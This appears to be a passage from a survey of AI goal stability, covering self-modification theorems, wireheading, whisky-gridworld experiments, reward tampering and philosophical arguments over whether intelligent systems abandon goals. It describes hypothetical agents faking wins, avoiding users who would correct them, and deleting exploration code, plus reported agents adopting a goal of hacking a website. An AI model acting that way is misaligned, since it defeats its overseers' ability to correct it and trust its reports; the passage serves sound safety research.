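The realistic agent could still cheat by hacking the chess program to report a win at every step. Its utility function is the reward it receives, so it would value this at about 10 by its present goal. The proof that it would not rewrite its utility function does not rule this out. As a possible remedy, *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations. An agent that wanted to win real games of chess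 would then gain nothing from a false report of victory. Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples, not a general proof.

### The main theorem

Theorem 16 generalises the realistic agent's refusal. Suppose that the agent's first policy, π₁, is optimal by the realistic valuation. Then at every later step t, whatever percepts have arrived,

Q(h, π_t(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h))

Here h is the history so far, and Q(h, a) is the realistic value of taking action a after that history, measured by the original utility function. The agent's policy at step t is π_t. According to the equation, even after many rewrites, the agent chooses an action worth exactly as much by the original utility function as the action the original agent would have chosen.

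The proof works forward one step at a time. The first policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose the policy at some step is optimal but selects a flawed successor, such as one that resigns whenever the opponent offers a draw. Because the agent assigns every percept a probability above zero, the flaw lowers the expected value of selecting this successor. The agent could have avoided the loss by making the same move and selecting its original policy. Its policy was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. So an optimal policy always selects a successor that will choose optimally at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to that successor.

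If there is a 1% chance of a draw offer at the next step and resigning would lower utility by 3 units, the flaw lowers the expected value by 0.9 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.027. A perfect optimiser rejects the successor for this reason alone, and would still do so if the loss were a thousand times smaller.

The guarantee covers only histories that the agent's own choices can lead to. A successor might be terrible at positions that arise from an opening it never plays. Everitt and colleagues note that this limit should not affect what the agent does. It could matter if something outside the model, such as an operator who overrides a move, put the agent in one of those positions.

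Hibbard had proved an earlier version of the result. He showed that an agent will never change its policy if it makes only changes that are strict improvements by its present utility function. His result depends largely on the agent keeping its current policy when the alternative is equally good. The ignorant chess player values both options at 5, so under Hibbard's rule it would leave itself alone, even though it doesn't know that the rewrite would ruin its play. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's statement holds for ignorant agents as well, and shows only that some optimal policy leaves itself alone. In their own theorem, the agent can break ties in any way it likes, and every optimal policy still makes only harmless changes. This guarantee is much more useful because designers usually can't choose which of several equally good policies a system will follow.

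### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 16 requires perfect optimisation from the start, so it applies poorly to recursive self-improvement. The equation implies that rewrites make the agent neither better nor worse at achieving its goal. A real system that rewrites itself to become more capable is, by definition, not yet optimal. If its estimates of value are off by 0.05, it can't reliably detect a flaw that lowers value by 0.027. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the guarantee no longer holds for agents with bounded rationality.

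The agent must also predict the effects of each change correctly. In the model, it knows exactly which policy or utility function each action will install. A real system usually knows only which lines of code or weights it is about to change, and has to work out how the change will affect its successor's behavior. The system that replaced its paperclip detector with an outline detector mistakenly treated the two routines as equivalent. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this difference between the model and real systems, and would like the agent to learn the consequences of self-modification instead of knowing them from the start.

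Finally, they assume that utility and beliefs do not depend on modifications. Two histories with the same moves and percepts must get the same score, and the agent must expect the same percepts to follow each, whatever changes it has made to itself. This means nobody can reward or punish the agent for the contents of its code. The assumption excludes the bargaining that Miller and colleagues describe, where a paperclip maker changes its goal because its programmers can see it and might switch the machine off.

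*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) studies agents without this protection. The environment can read the agent's code but can't alter it. The paper uses a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit to examine whether agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can get an extremely high reward by permanently limiting itself to some default action.

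Suppose the chess player will receive a reward of 1 at every step if it turns itself into a program that always types the same move. A realistic agent values the offer at 10 and refusing at 5, so it accepts, which is correct by its own goal. This does not contradict Theorem 16, which assumes that rewards do not depend on the agent's code. But if the agent has misunderstood the offer, it ends up with almost no reward and can no longer recover. A system's prospects also depend on its internals when developers inspect it before deciding whether to deploy it, so many real systems probably violate the theorem's assumption.

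### Learning methods that ignore changes to themselves

The theorem also requires an agent that values the future realistically, and some common learning methods do not produce one. Everitt and colleagues worry most about hedonistic agents, which they think designers may create by building systems to optimise the reward of each moment, as in reinforcement learning. Experiments on a very simple kind of self-modification show that some reinforcement-learning methods behave more like the ignorant agent.

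*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, includes one where an agent crosses a grid to reach gold and can drink a flask of whisky on the way. The whisky earns a small reward, but after drinking it the agent often moves at random. Suppose the gold is worth 50 and the whisky 5, and a drunk agent wanders so long that the gold is worth only 20 to it on average. Ignoring discounting on the way there, drinking is worth 25, compared with 50 for staying sober.

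Q-learning, a standard method, gets this wrong. It estimates the value of each action in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The calculation therefore treats the best action as the one the agent will take next, even when the agent is too drunk to take it reliably. The estimate for drinking approaches 55, so the agent drinks.

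*AI Safety Gridworlds* contrasts Q-learning with Sarsa, a related method that learns to avoid the whisky. The paper's explanation is that Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it learns about the best policy instead of the one it is following, while Sarsa is "on-policy" and adapts to the weaknesses of its own behaviour.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this explanation is wrong. Sarsa updates its estimates using the value of the agent's next action, but when the agent is drunk, the action its policy chose can differ from the action it carried out. Virtual Sarsa uses the chosen action, and Empirical Sarsa uses the one carried out. Both are on-policy, but on a smaller version of the grid, Virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky, as Q-learning did, while Empirical Sarsa learned to avoid it. Evolution strategies, which try out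 many policies and favour those that earn the most total reward, also learned to avoid it. The result depends on whether the method's estimates take account of the actions that the agent carries out.

More training does not solve the problem. Langlois and Everitt prove that, if the agent tries every action in every situation often enough, both Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge on the values that would be correct if nothing ever interfered with the agent's choices. The agent can therefore drink the whisky repeatedly without learning that drinking makes it worse at reaching the gold. Designers can fix this case by recording the action the agent chose before the whisky interfered, so that the agent treats its random stumbling as part of the environment, but this does not work for every kind of modification.

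These experiments use tiny grids, and the whisky damages the agent's control over its actions without changing its goal. But they show that a system can learn very well in general and still fail to account for the effects of changing itself. A developer who wants the protection of Theorem 16 therefore has to check how the training method handles such changes, and can't assume that a capable system will have learned their effects.

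### When a realistic agent is the wrong design

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will keep acting on its original utility function, including any mistakes in it. Everitt and colleagues describe two related problems. Some designers want an agent to start with a rough utility function and improve it as it learns what people want. A realistic agent judges each of these improvements by the rough version, so it will want to modify itself to stop learning. Designers may also make an agent take occasional random actions so that it discovers things it would otherwise miss. If these actions lower its expected utility, a realistic agent may delete the code that produces them.

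Later work separates the choice of utility function from the agent's awareness of future changes. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses the term "current-RF optimization" for scoring predicted futures by the current reward function, and presents this as an elegant way to remove an agent's incentive to tamper with that function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) divides such agents into those that consider how a later change of reward function would affect their behaviour and those that ignore it, a distinction similar to the one between realistic and ignorant agents.

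In one of its examples, an agent's initial reward function favours gathering rocks, and a user may change that function. An agent that takes this possibility into account will avoid the user and keep gathering rocks. An agent that ignored it would have no reason to avoid the user, so it would be easier to correct. But like the ignorant chess player, it might ruin its own reward function by accident.

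## Whether greater intelligence would lead a system to dismiss its goals

The realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not evaluate whether its utility function is worth maximising. People drawn to the idea that an intelligent system would outgrow its goals suspect that a really intelligent system would do this, and that one able to work out new physics would eventually notice that a universe full of paperclips is pointless.

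Several philosophers and AI researchers have offered arguments that would support this suspicion. Most do not endorse the full thesis, but their arguments help show what would have to be true for greater intelligence to make a system less committed to its goal.

### Would a system correct an obvious mistake?

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacks a well-known scenario in which programmers tell a superintelligent system to maximise human happiness, and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. The programmers protest that they never meant this, but it carries on regardless. Loosemore thinks no system could be intelligent enough to overpower humanity and still behave this way. His argument is roughly:

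1. A superintelligent system knows that its own reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts have blurry edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short.
2. If it presses on with the drip after its makers have pointed out the error, it is treating its own conclusion as beyond doubt. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
3. A coherent, intelligent system could not tolerate the contradiction between knowing that it is fallible and acting as if it were not.
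4. It would therefore redesign itself to remove the doctrine, and would give up the drip.

He blames the scenario on one kind of design, a logical system that stores its knowledge and goals as explicit statements and calculates expected utilities from them. He prefers "swarm relaxation", in which huge numbers of simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, so no single goal statement can control the system. He says that no logical system has reached human-level general intelligence, while about seven billion people, whom he counts as swarm systems, have it. He expects even a badly designed logical system to turn itself into a swarm system. Critics accuse him of attributing human values to machines, and he answers that he assumes only logical consistency.

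A system can ignore its makers' wishes without contradicting itself, because understanding what people want is different from caring about it. Suppose a system built to make paperclips is stamping outlines out of foil, and its makers tell it that they wanted wire paperclips. It can believe them, and may even have worked this out before they complained, since predicting people is useful. But its goal is to maximise the number of objects that its detector counts, and its makers' wishes don't change that number. If they showed that the foil outlines soon crumble and drop out of the count, it would have made a mistake by its own standard and would correct it. Their actual complaint, that it counts the wrong things, is true but gives it no reason to count differently.

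The same distinction answers an older objection from Hibbard, which Loosemore endorses. Yudkowsky imagined a system that learned to value smiling faces and filled the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a system able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human one. It probably could, but Yudkowsky's scenario requires only that the classifier inside the system's goal fail to distinguish them.

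Loosemore's argument is stronger if the goal refers to what the makers intended. Suppose the system's goal is to make whatever they meant by "paperclip", and it is 90% sure that foil outlines qualify. A million outlines are then worth an expected 900,000 paperclips. After the makers protest, its confidence falls to 1% and the same outlines are worth 10,000, so it would do better to make 50,000 wire ones. Here the protest is evidence about the goal, and a system that recognized it was fallible would take it into account. But designers have to give the system this goal while it is still too primitive to understand "what we meant". The eventual superintelligence would understand the phrase, but it won't exist yet when they need its help to program the earlier system.

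Loosemore also suggests adding separate code that checks the system's motives against what the programmers say they intended. He quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a system told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why a system that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire them before consulting them. The question is fair if every plan must meet that requirement, but if the programmers' satisfaction is just another quantity to maximise, rewiring them could well score highest.

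His prediction that the system would redesign itself has a similar gap. A rigid logical system might well adopt more flexible reasoning to make fewer mistakes in pursuing its goal, but it would have no comparable reason to make the goal itself more flexible.

### Reasoning about means and reasoning about ends

A chess program knows nothing about the world beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to step outside the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, call this widening the frame. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A dangerous AI system would need to be more like the general. This gives the outgrowing thesis a second argument:

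1. A system could threaten humanity only if it could widen the frame to take in whatever was relevant.
2. No principled line separates this ability from the ability to ask whether its own goal is worth pursuing.
3. People, who have this ability, sometimes revise their goals and act on the new ones.
4. A dangerous superintelligence could therefore be expected to do the same, unless something prevented it.

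Müller and Cannon's own conclusion is narrower. They think the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI could escape human control requires general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for skill at achieving given goals.

They illustrate the problem with an imaginary, vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. On the usual account, it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find this distinction arbitrary. To explain it, one might suggest that the system can't reflect on its goals, never does, reflects without revising them, or revises them without acting on the result. They object to each suggestion on the grounds that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result.

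Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers these possibilities one at a time. He rejects the first because a superintelligence can by definition do what people can. He also rejects the last, since a system's goal is what it acts towards. He leaves open how often a system would reflect on its final goal, but he expects reflection to change the goal rarely or never, because the system would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. The exceptions are bargains and threats of the kind Miller and colleagues describe.

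Häggström separates two meanings of "accessible". A thought may be accessible to a system in the sense that the system can consider it, or in the sense that the system can come to believe it. A superintelligence can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely than a fool to believe it. Häggström applies this distinction to one of Müller and Cannon's examples, "Killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal". If utility means the number of Go games won, and the killing leaves that number unchanged, its utility is zero and the claim is false. If utility means the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, the claim may be true and the system may know it. But the system's goal is to win at Go, so it has no reason to act on this knowledge.

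Häggström seems to be right that the line is not arbitrary. The thoughts that the Go program is supposed to reach all help it win more games. Knowing about its power supply serves that purpose, while ranking goals by their moral worth usually does not. So a system can consider any range of facts and still evaluate each one by its bearing on Go.

### Learning what the goal is

The instruction to maximise paperclips leaves a surprising amount open. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether staples count, or clips only 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. Would something still be a paperclip if nobody could ever use it, because the system had already turned all the paper and all the people into more clips? Programmers could not settle every such question in advance, and Petersen builds his argument on this:

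1. Designers can't fully specify a complex final goal, so the system has to learn it.
2. Learning a final goal means reasoning about what to value, and the standard for such reasoning is overall coherence among the system's beliefs and aims.
3. A coherent system takes account of its successors' aims, and also of its predecessors' aims, including those of its human designers.
4. The designers' aims are bound up with everyone else's, and making one's own goals cohere with everyone's is more or less what ethical reasoning is.
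5. A superintelligence with a complex goal would therefore tend to be ethical.

Petersen appeals to coherence to answer a puzzle that he names after David Hume. If a system changes its final goal for a reason, the standard that supplied the reason seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the system has learned nothing. Petersen thinks that coherence is too formal to be a goal but substantial enough to guide a choice. For example, a goal that both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres is incoherent, so the system has to resolve the conflict somehow. He also mentions Ebenezer Scrooge, who comes to value good cheer over money. It is hard to say whether Scrooge acquired a new final goal or discovered what his vague wish for happiness had always required.

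Petersen borrows Bostrom's idea that a shared goal, or "teleological thread", may link successive versions of a program, and argues that the thread also extends back to the program's designers. A system built to make paperclips should therefore ask why its designers wanted them, and it will conclude that they wanted useful ones. Even if the designer was a mad scientist bent on revenge, her aims grew out of other people's, so the system would find no sharp point at which to stop tracing the thread back.

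This backward step looks like the weak one. A system has an obvious reason to care what its successors want, because they will decide how many paperclips there are, but it has no such reason to care what its predecessors wanted. Their wishes are excellent evidence of what the designers meant, but a system that counts foil outlines as paperclips can know its whole ancestry and still have a coherent plan to make more of them. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that someone like the emperor Caligula could be coherent while trying to maximise suffering. Making one's goals cohere with everyone else's would be demanding, but coherence alone doesn't require a system to include everyone else's goals.

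Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%, which is roughly the combined probability of five independent steps with an 80% chance each. He also concedes that his argument would not help if someone could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy and dimensions, and the simple goal of maximising the number of such paperclips were enough to produce a superintelligence.

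Even if the argument is correct, such a system works out the details of its goal instead of dismissing it, and ends up making useful paperclips. Once it finishes learning, it has a definite goal and the usual reason to protect that goal, including any mistakes it made while learning it.

### Goals that shift with experience

In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), the AI researcher Pei Wang gives a different reason to doubt that goals would last. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient, and argues from there:

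1. A general-purpose system always faces problems for which it has too little knowledge and computing power, so it must learn from experience.
2. It derives new goals from those it was given, using beliefs that experience keeps changing.
3. The derived goals need not follow logically from the original ones, and may come to dominate its decisions.
4. So designers can't fix what an intelligent system will pursue by choosing its initial goals.

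Wang's *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012) explains how this might happen. With limited resources, a system can't consider all its goals at every decision or keep a complete record of where each came from. Suppose the paperclip maker adopts the goal of pleasing a steel supplier. Years later it has switched to aluminium, but it has lost the record of why it adopted that goal, so it keeps pleasing the supplier as an end in itself. Wang doesn't think such changes are necessarily bad, since human nature also grew out of animal nature and departed from it. He would rely mainly on educating a system well, as parents do with children, though he doesn't expect this to guarantee safety.

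Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, which studied AI safety, replies that a system's instrumental goals will adapt, but an advanced system will have reason to preserve its final ones. If the supplier matters only because of paperclips, a capable system should notice that it no longer needs the supplier. This assumes the system can still tell which of its goals is final, but on Wang's account it may have lost the information it needs to do so.

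Wang could be right about this even if the outgrowing thesis is false. In his account, the paperclip maker changes course because it lacks enough knowledge and memory, and it never judges paperclips worthless. A system with more memory could keep more of the records that tie its derived goals to the original one. Wang would answer that even this system would meet problems beyond its resources. Still, he is describing goal drift, which greater capability might well slow.

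### People who change their aims

People often give up their aims. A lawyer retrains as a nurse, and a monk takes a vow of celibacy despite his evolved drives. Müller and Cannon claim that even someone raised to care only about paperclips could reflect on this goal and revise it. If intelligence makes such changes possible, a far more intelligent system might make them more readily.

Many of these examples involve only instrumental goals. If the lawyer always wanted to help people and has found that nursing helps them more, her final goal hasn't changed. Other cases are harder to explain this way, and Dung offers two replies to them in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* One is to treat basic biological drives as people's final goals, because people don't revise the goal of breathing or eating. This reply is not very convincing, because hunger strikers come close to revising the goal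 of eating, and few people would say they ultimately live for food.

Dung's other reply is that AI systems may get their final goals differently from people. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function, which stays the same while the system becomes better at earning reward. Video-game systems sometimes learn to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely, and they do so with great skill. In such systems, how well the system earns reward is independent of what the reward function favours. In people, wanting and reasoning may be much more closely connected.

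Häggström doubts that human flexibility is a sign of intelligence. He suggests that people try out different aims because they have little insight into what their final goals are, if they have any. A paperclip maximiser would not lack this insight. The closest human equivalent he can think of is an addict who robs his mother to pay for his next dose of heroin.

In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some people become kinder as they grow wiser, but trace this to motives those people already had. Someone torn between spite and a wish for harmony may choose harmony after reflection, but a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined is more likely to become more dangerous. An AI system would have stranger drives, and it would settle conflicts among them using other strange drives. It would repair whatever it regarded as a flaw,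 but it probably wouldn't regard indifference to human welfare as one unless it already cared about human welfare, or at least wanted to care.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of the outgrowing thesis. They think that a system with a jumble of drives might well discard some of them on reflection, including any vaguely humane ones its developers had managed to instil. For example, it might replace something like curiosity with a calculation of what each piece of information is worth. But they reject the hope that reflection would lead the system towards anything people would recognise as better.

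### From moral knowledge to motivation

That hope is justified only if something would lead very different minds to similar goals. The usual candidate is objective morality. A superintelligence could presumably discover moral truths, if there are any, and perhaps it would then act on them whatever it had wanted before. Häggström calls the assumptions behind this idea the "Moral Realism Tall Order": an objectively true morality exists (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is (moral cognitivism, in his usage), and this knowledge compels the agent to act accordingly (moral internalism). He is sceptical, but grants that if all three were true, a paperclip maximiser could be expected to abandon its goal.

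Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the actual share is probably lower. A survey can't settle whether the views are true, but defenders of the outgrowing thesis clearly can't assume that others accept both.

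Dung also argues that even a strong version of internalism would not make a superintelligence moral. On this version, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give sound moral advice, but have no inclination to behave morally. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she is making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she says "ought" without really meaning it. Similarly, a superintelligence could announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply only that the announcement was not a sincere moral judgement, and would not prevent the killing.

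If making a moral judgement requires motivation, intelligence alone may not be enough to make one. The problem then moves from the last part of the Tall Order to the one before it. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only those who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational. An AI system might not meet such a condition, or its other motives might outweigh the moral one.

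Dung also reports a more empirical argument from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation may depend on the same capacities as learning to respond to its other features, and points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If so, highly intelligent systems would tend to acquire moral abilities too. Dung replies that having moral abilities doesn't guarantee being motivated by them. A system may need to understand cruelty very well to predict people, yet not mind it at all. To undermine the orthogonality thesis, he says, someone would have to show that a system can't acquire certain problem-solving abilities unless it has particular final goals.

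A system that did come to act on objective morality might still be dangerous. Häggström discusses a possibility raised by Bostrom, that the true morality requires agents to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that followed it might convert as much matter as it could, including human bodies, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. That would kill everyone, even though the system had abandoned an earlier goal such as making paperclips.

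### A goal that allows for its own revision

A system could also give up paperclips on reflection even without an objective morality. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't decide that preserving ecosystems is more worthwhile, and switch to that. Häggström answered that a system which did this had never been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a goal that is worthier by standard W, then pursue that instead".

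Designers might build such a system deliberately. Giving up paperclips would then count as a success, and greater intelligence would help the system identify the goals that W selects. But W would then function as a final goal, and the system would have the usual reason to protect it. The outcome would depend on how well the designers had specified W. Suppose they wanted W to select the goals that people would endorse after careful thought, but their specification measured how many people an argument persuades. The system might then replace paperclips with a goal that is easy to argue for but that people would reject after careful thought.

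Greater intelligence would lead a system to dismiss its goals only if moral beliefs motivate any mind that holds them, or if the system's goal already includes a standard for its own revision. Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate every mind in this way. A standard for revision would come from how the designers built or trained the system, and greater intelligence would not supply one if they had left it out.

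### Trivial by whose standard?

Much of the thesis's appeal comes from using paperclips as the example, because people consider them trivial. Any system as intelligent as a person could work out that people think this. But a thing is trivial only by some standard. By human standards the billionth paperclip is worth almost nothing, while a utility function that counts paperclips values it exactly as much as the first. A system with that utility function can understand the human standard, but it will act on its own utility function.

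In the story of the office-supplies company, the system also learns where its goal came from and finds no reason to keep pursuing it. People are often in the same position. A woman may learn that she likes sugar because a taste for it helped her ancestors survive, and go on liking it. She probably can't give a further reason for wanting to avoid pain either. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, so the lack of a further reason doesn't count against the goal. The system would also need a motive to do nothing, and a system that wants only paperclips has none, because idleness produces no paperclips.

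If no argument would lead a paperclip maximiser to change its goal, that does not make all goals equally good. People can still have good reasons to condemn it. Müller and Cannon suggest that defenders of the risk argument could rescue it by adopting relativism, but could then say only that extinction is bad "in my ethics" and could not discuss whether someone else's ethics is better. Häggström, who is highly sceptical of moral realism, calls this a straw man and says he debates the merits of ethical positions almost daily.

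### What the replies take for granted

Most of these replies assume a system with a definite final goal. Häggström admits that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular for this reason. He rules out the switch to ecosystem preservation because it would contradict the assumption that the system's goal is to maximise paperclips, but part of the dispute is whether a superintelligence could have such a stable goal. At most, the replies show that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would not reason its way to abandoning its goal, not that anyone's training methods would produce such a system.

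*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly accuses defenders of the orthogonality thesis of arguing that high intelligence and bad motives can go together in theory, then overestimating the likelihood of hostile AI on that basis. Dung's point about reinforcement learning is meant to apply to real systems, but he leaves open whether developers could train the broad abilities of a superintelligence with just any reward function. If only some reward functions would work, intelligence would limit the range of possible goals. He is also unsure what would count as the final goal of a system that learned in some other way.

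Häggström, who credits the idea to Armstrong, pictures a system's goal as a point that may move through a space of possible goals as the system revises it. At one extreme, almost every point is a possible resting place, so the system can keep almost any goal it starts with. At the other, which corresponds to the Moral Realism Tall Order, every path leads to the one true morality. The goal might also never settle, or there might be a moderate number of resting places, each attracting systems that start nearby. In that last case, designers who aimed for paperclips could end up with something else. They would have to find out which resting places people would find acceptable and start the system close enough to one of them.

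## Systems whose goals are mixed, vague or open to reinterpretation

The argument for goal preservation assumes that a system has one goal by which it can judge any proposed change. A trained neural network may not have such a goal, because training strengthens whatever tendencies earn reward, and these need not add up to a single ranking of outcomes. It is unclear what "protecting its goal" would mean for a system when one of its drives counts against a proposed change and another counts in favour, as with the paperclip maker that also wanted its owners to be able to correct it.

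Theorists do not have to model agents as utility maximisers either. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the subject for mathematicians, describes two ways to formalise an agent. Both include a model of how the world works, but one adds a utility function and the other a "goal distribution".

### Settling a conflict among drives

A system with conflicting drives might reflect on them and decide which to keep. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would have only its current preferences to guide this decision. They compare such a system to people, whom evolution shaped to spread their genes. Most people would still rather love a few children than spend all their time in sperm or egg donor clinics, and on reflection they see nothing wrong with this preference.

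In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) uses the same comparison to suggest that a system that understood itself might find its assigned goal as banal as people find compulsive reproduction. But as Tegmark explains, evolution gave people a jumble of preferences, such as a taste for sweet food, that happened to promote gene replication in their ancestors' environment. People never had gene replication itself as a goal, so they did not abandon it. The comparison is therefore better evidence that training could fail to instil the intended goal than that a system would discard a goal it really has.

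Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is curiosity. Suppose training gives the paperclip maker an urge to investigate anything unfamiliar, because unfamiliar things sometimes turn out to be useful. A more capable version can estimate the usefulness directly. Testing a new alloy takes as much time as making 10 paperclips and has a 5% chance of yielding 1,000 more, so its expected yield is 50. Watching an unfamiliar beetle takes just as long and yields nothing. A system following the urge would do both, but the calculation justifies only the alloy test. People tend to value curiosity for its own sake and would want to keep the urge. A system without that attachment might well delete the urge and rely on the calculation.

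The example suggests that drives are more likely to survive reflection if they concern future outcomes. An urge to look at whatever is currently unfamiliar doesn't include a preference for being curious next year, so it gives the system no reason to keep its curiosity. A goal of having many paperclips next year does give it a reason to refuse changes that would reduce the number. If developers instilled kindness only as an impulse to help whoever is present, the system might delete that too, even if the impulse had usually outweighed the paperclip goal in its daily behaviour.

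Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the outcome to depend on small accidents. They know several people who trace their adult philosophy to a thought they had around age six, and who doubt they would have had it later. This evidence is only anecdotal, but a system that can rewrite itself could make the effect of such an accident permanent. Its core preferences might eventually stop changing, a state known as reflective equilibrium.

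In *The alignment stability problem*, the AI safety researcher Seth Herd suggests that a system with many goals might end up with only one as it reflects on and modifies itself. He notes that people don't do this, but that they have limited intelligence and little ability to change themselves.

A system can be consistent without collapsing its goals into one, because a utility function that gives equal weight to paperclips and staples is as consistent as one that counts only paperclips. But a system with both goals may still pursue only one. If a factory can make 1,000 paperclips a day, 900 staples, or any mixture in between, a system that maximises the total number of items will make only paperclips. It will make both only if each extra item is worth less than the last. For example, if the system adds the square roots of the two quantities, splitting the day equally scores about 44, while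 making only paperclips scores about 32. So a developer who sees a system balancing two aims can't assume that it will still balance them once it has turned its drives into exact weights.

### Reasoning about the top goal

An agent built on a language model might also change its view of what its top goal is. Developers train such agents to work on whatever goal the user gives them. On long tasks, an agent does better if it checks whether each step serves the larger purpose, since misunderstanding its subgoals wastes effort. If it keeps making this check, it may eventually reason about why it is following the user's instructions at all.

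An agent's weights contain no written statement of its top goal, and its behaviour in training might fit several about equally well, such as following instructions, behaving ethically, finishing tasks, or producing whatever its trainers would have rated highly. These goals lead to different actions in unfamiliar situations. If the agent decides that one of them is its real goal and stores that conclusion in long-term memory, the conclusion can affect everything it does later.

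An agent can reason about a goal without changing it. People can question why they get thirsty and still get thirsty, and developers train models heavily to follow instructions. But training tends to discourage reinterpretation only as strongly as the training tasks require, which may not be enough when an agent meets a new reason to reinterpret its goal.

It is hard to predict where such reasoning would lead. Current agents can take up goals that no person gave them. According to *Math for AI safety*, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face in July 2026 after another AI agent gave it to them, though this does not show that they had reflected on their top goal.

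### When learning changes what a goal refers to

Learning more about the world can lead a system to pursue something different, even if the wording of its goal stays the same. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) studies an agent that replaces its ontology, meaning its model of what the world contains and what states it can be in. A goal that refers to things in the old model may have no clear meaning in the new one, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that makes no reference to atoms, it has to work out what its goal means in that model before it can plan.

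Designers could avoid the crisis by basing the agent's utility on its observations, which mean the same thing under any model. De Blanc rejects this because people want changes in the world, and an agent might manipulate a signal that only stands for those changes. He proposes translating the old utility function instead:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

Here s is a state in the new model, o is a state in the old one, and φ(o | s) is the probability that the translation matches s to o. The sum runs over all old states.

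To find φ, de Blanc looks for translations in both directions between the old and new models, so that each can be used in place of the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models' predictions of what the agent will observe should also agree.

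He tests this on an agent in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The best translation found in ten runs of a search matches each end cell to the old cell at that end, the second cell to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It splits the new middle cell about evenly between the old second and third. The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

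The method translates a goal in the middle of the corridor less exactly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same translation would make the fourth of the five cells worth 1 and the middle cell worth about 0.5. If something blocked the fourth cell, the agent would stand in the middle cell and count this as half a success, though its original goal had no half successes. The search also found other, inferior translations, so a less thorough search might have given the agent a different goal. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models.

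A richer concept can split in more ways. Suppose the paperclip maker started with a single category, "paperclip", and everything in it had a looped shape, gripped paper and ended up in use. Its new model treats these as three separate properties. It can now choose between three plans:

| Plan | Looped objects | Objects that grip paper | Objects people will use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wire clips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
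| Loops of very thin wire | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Sprung plastic pegs | 0 | 6,000 | 500 |

If the system gives each property a third of the weight, the thin loops score highest with 3,000 points, against about 2,170 for the pegs and 1,000 for the ordinary clips. If it gives shape only 20% and the other two 40% each, the pegs score highest with 2,600. If it counts only objects with all three properties, the ordinary clips score highest. The system could not work out which rule to use by learning more about paperclips, because its original goal never required it to separate the three properties.

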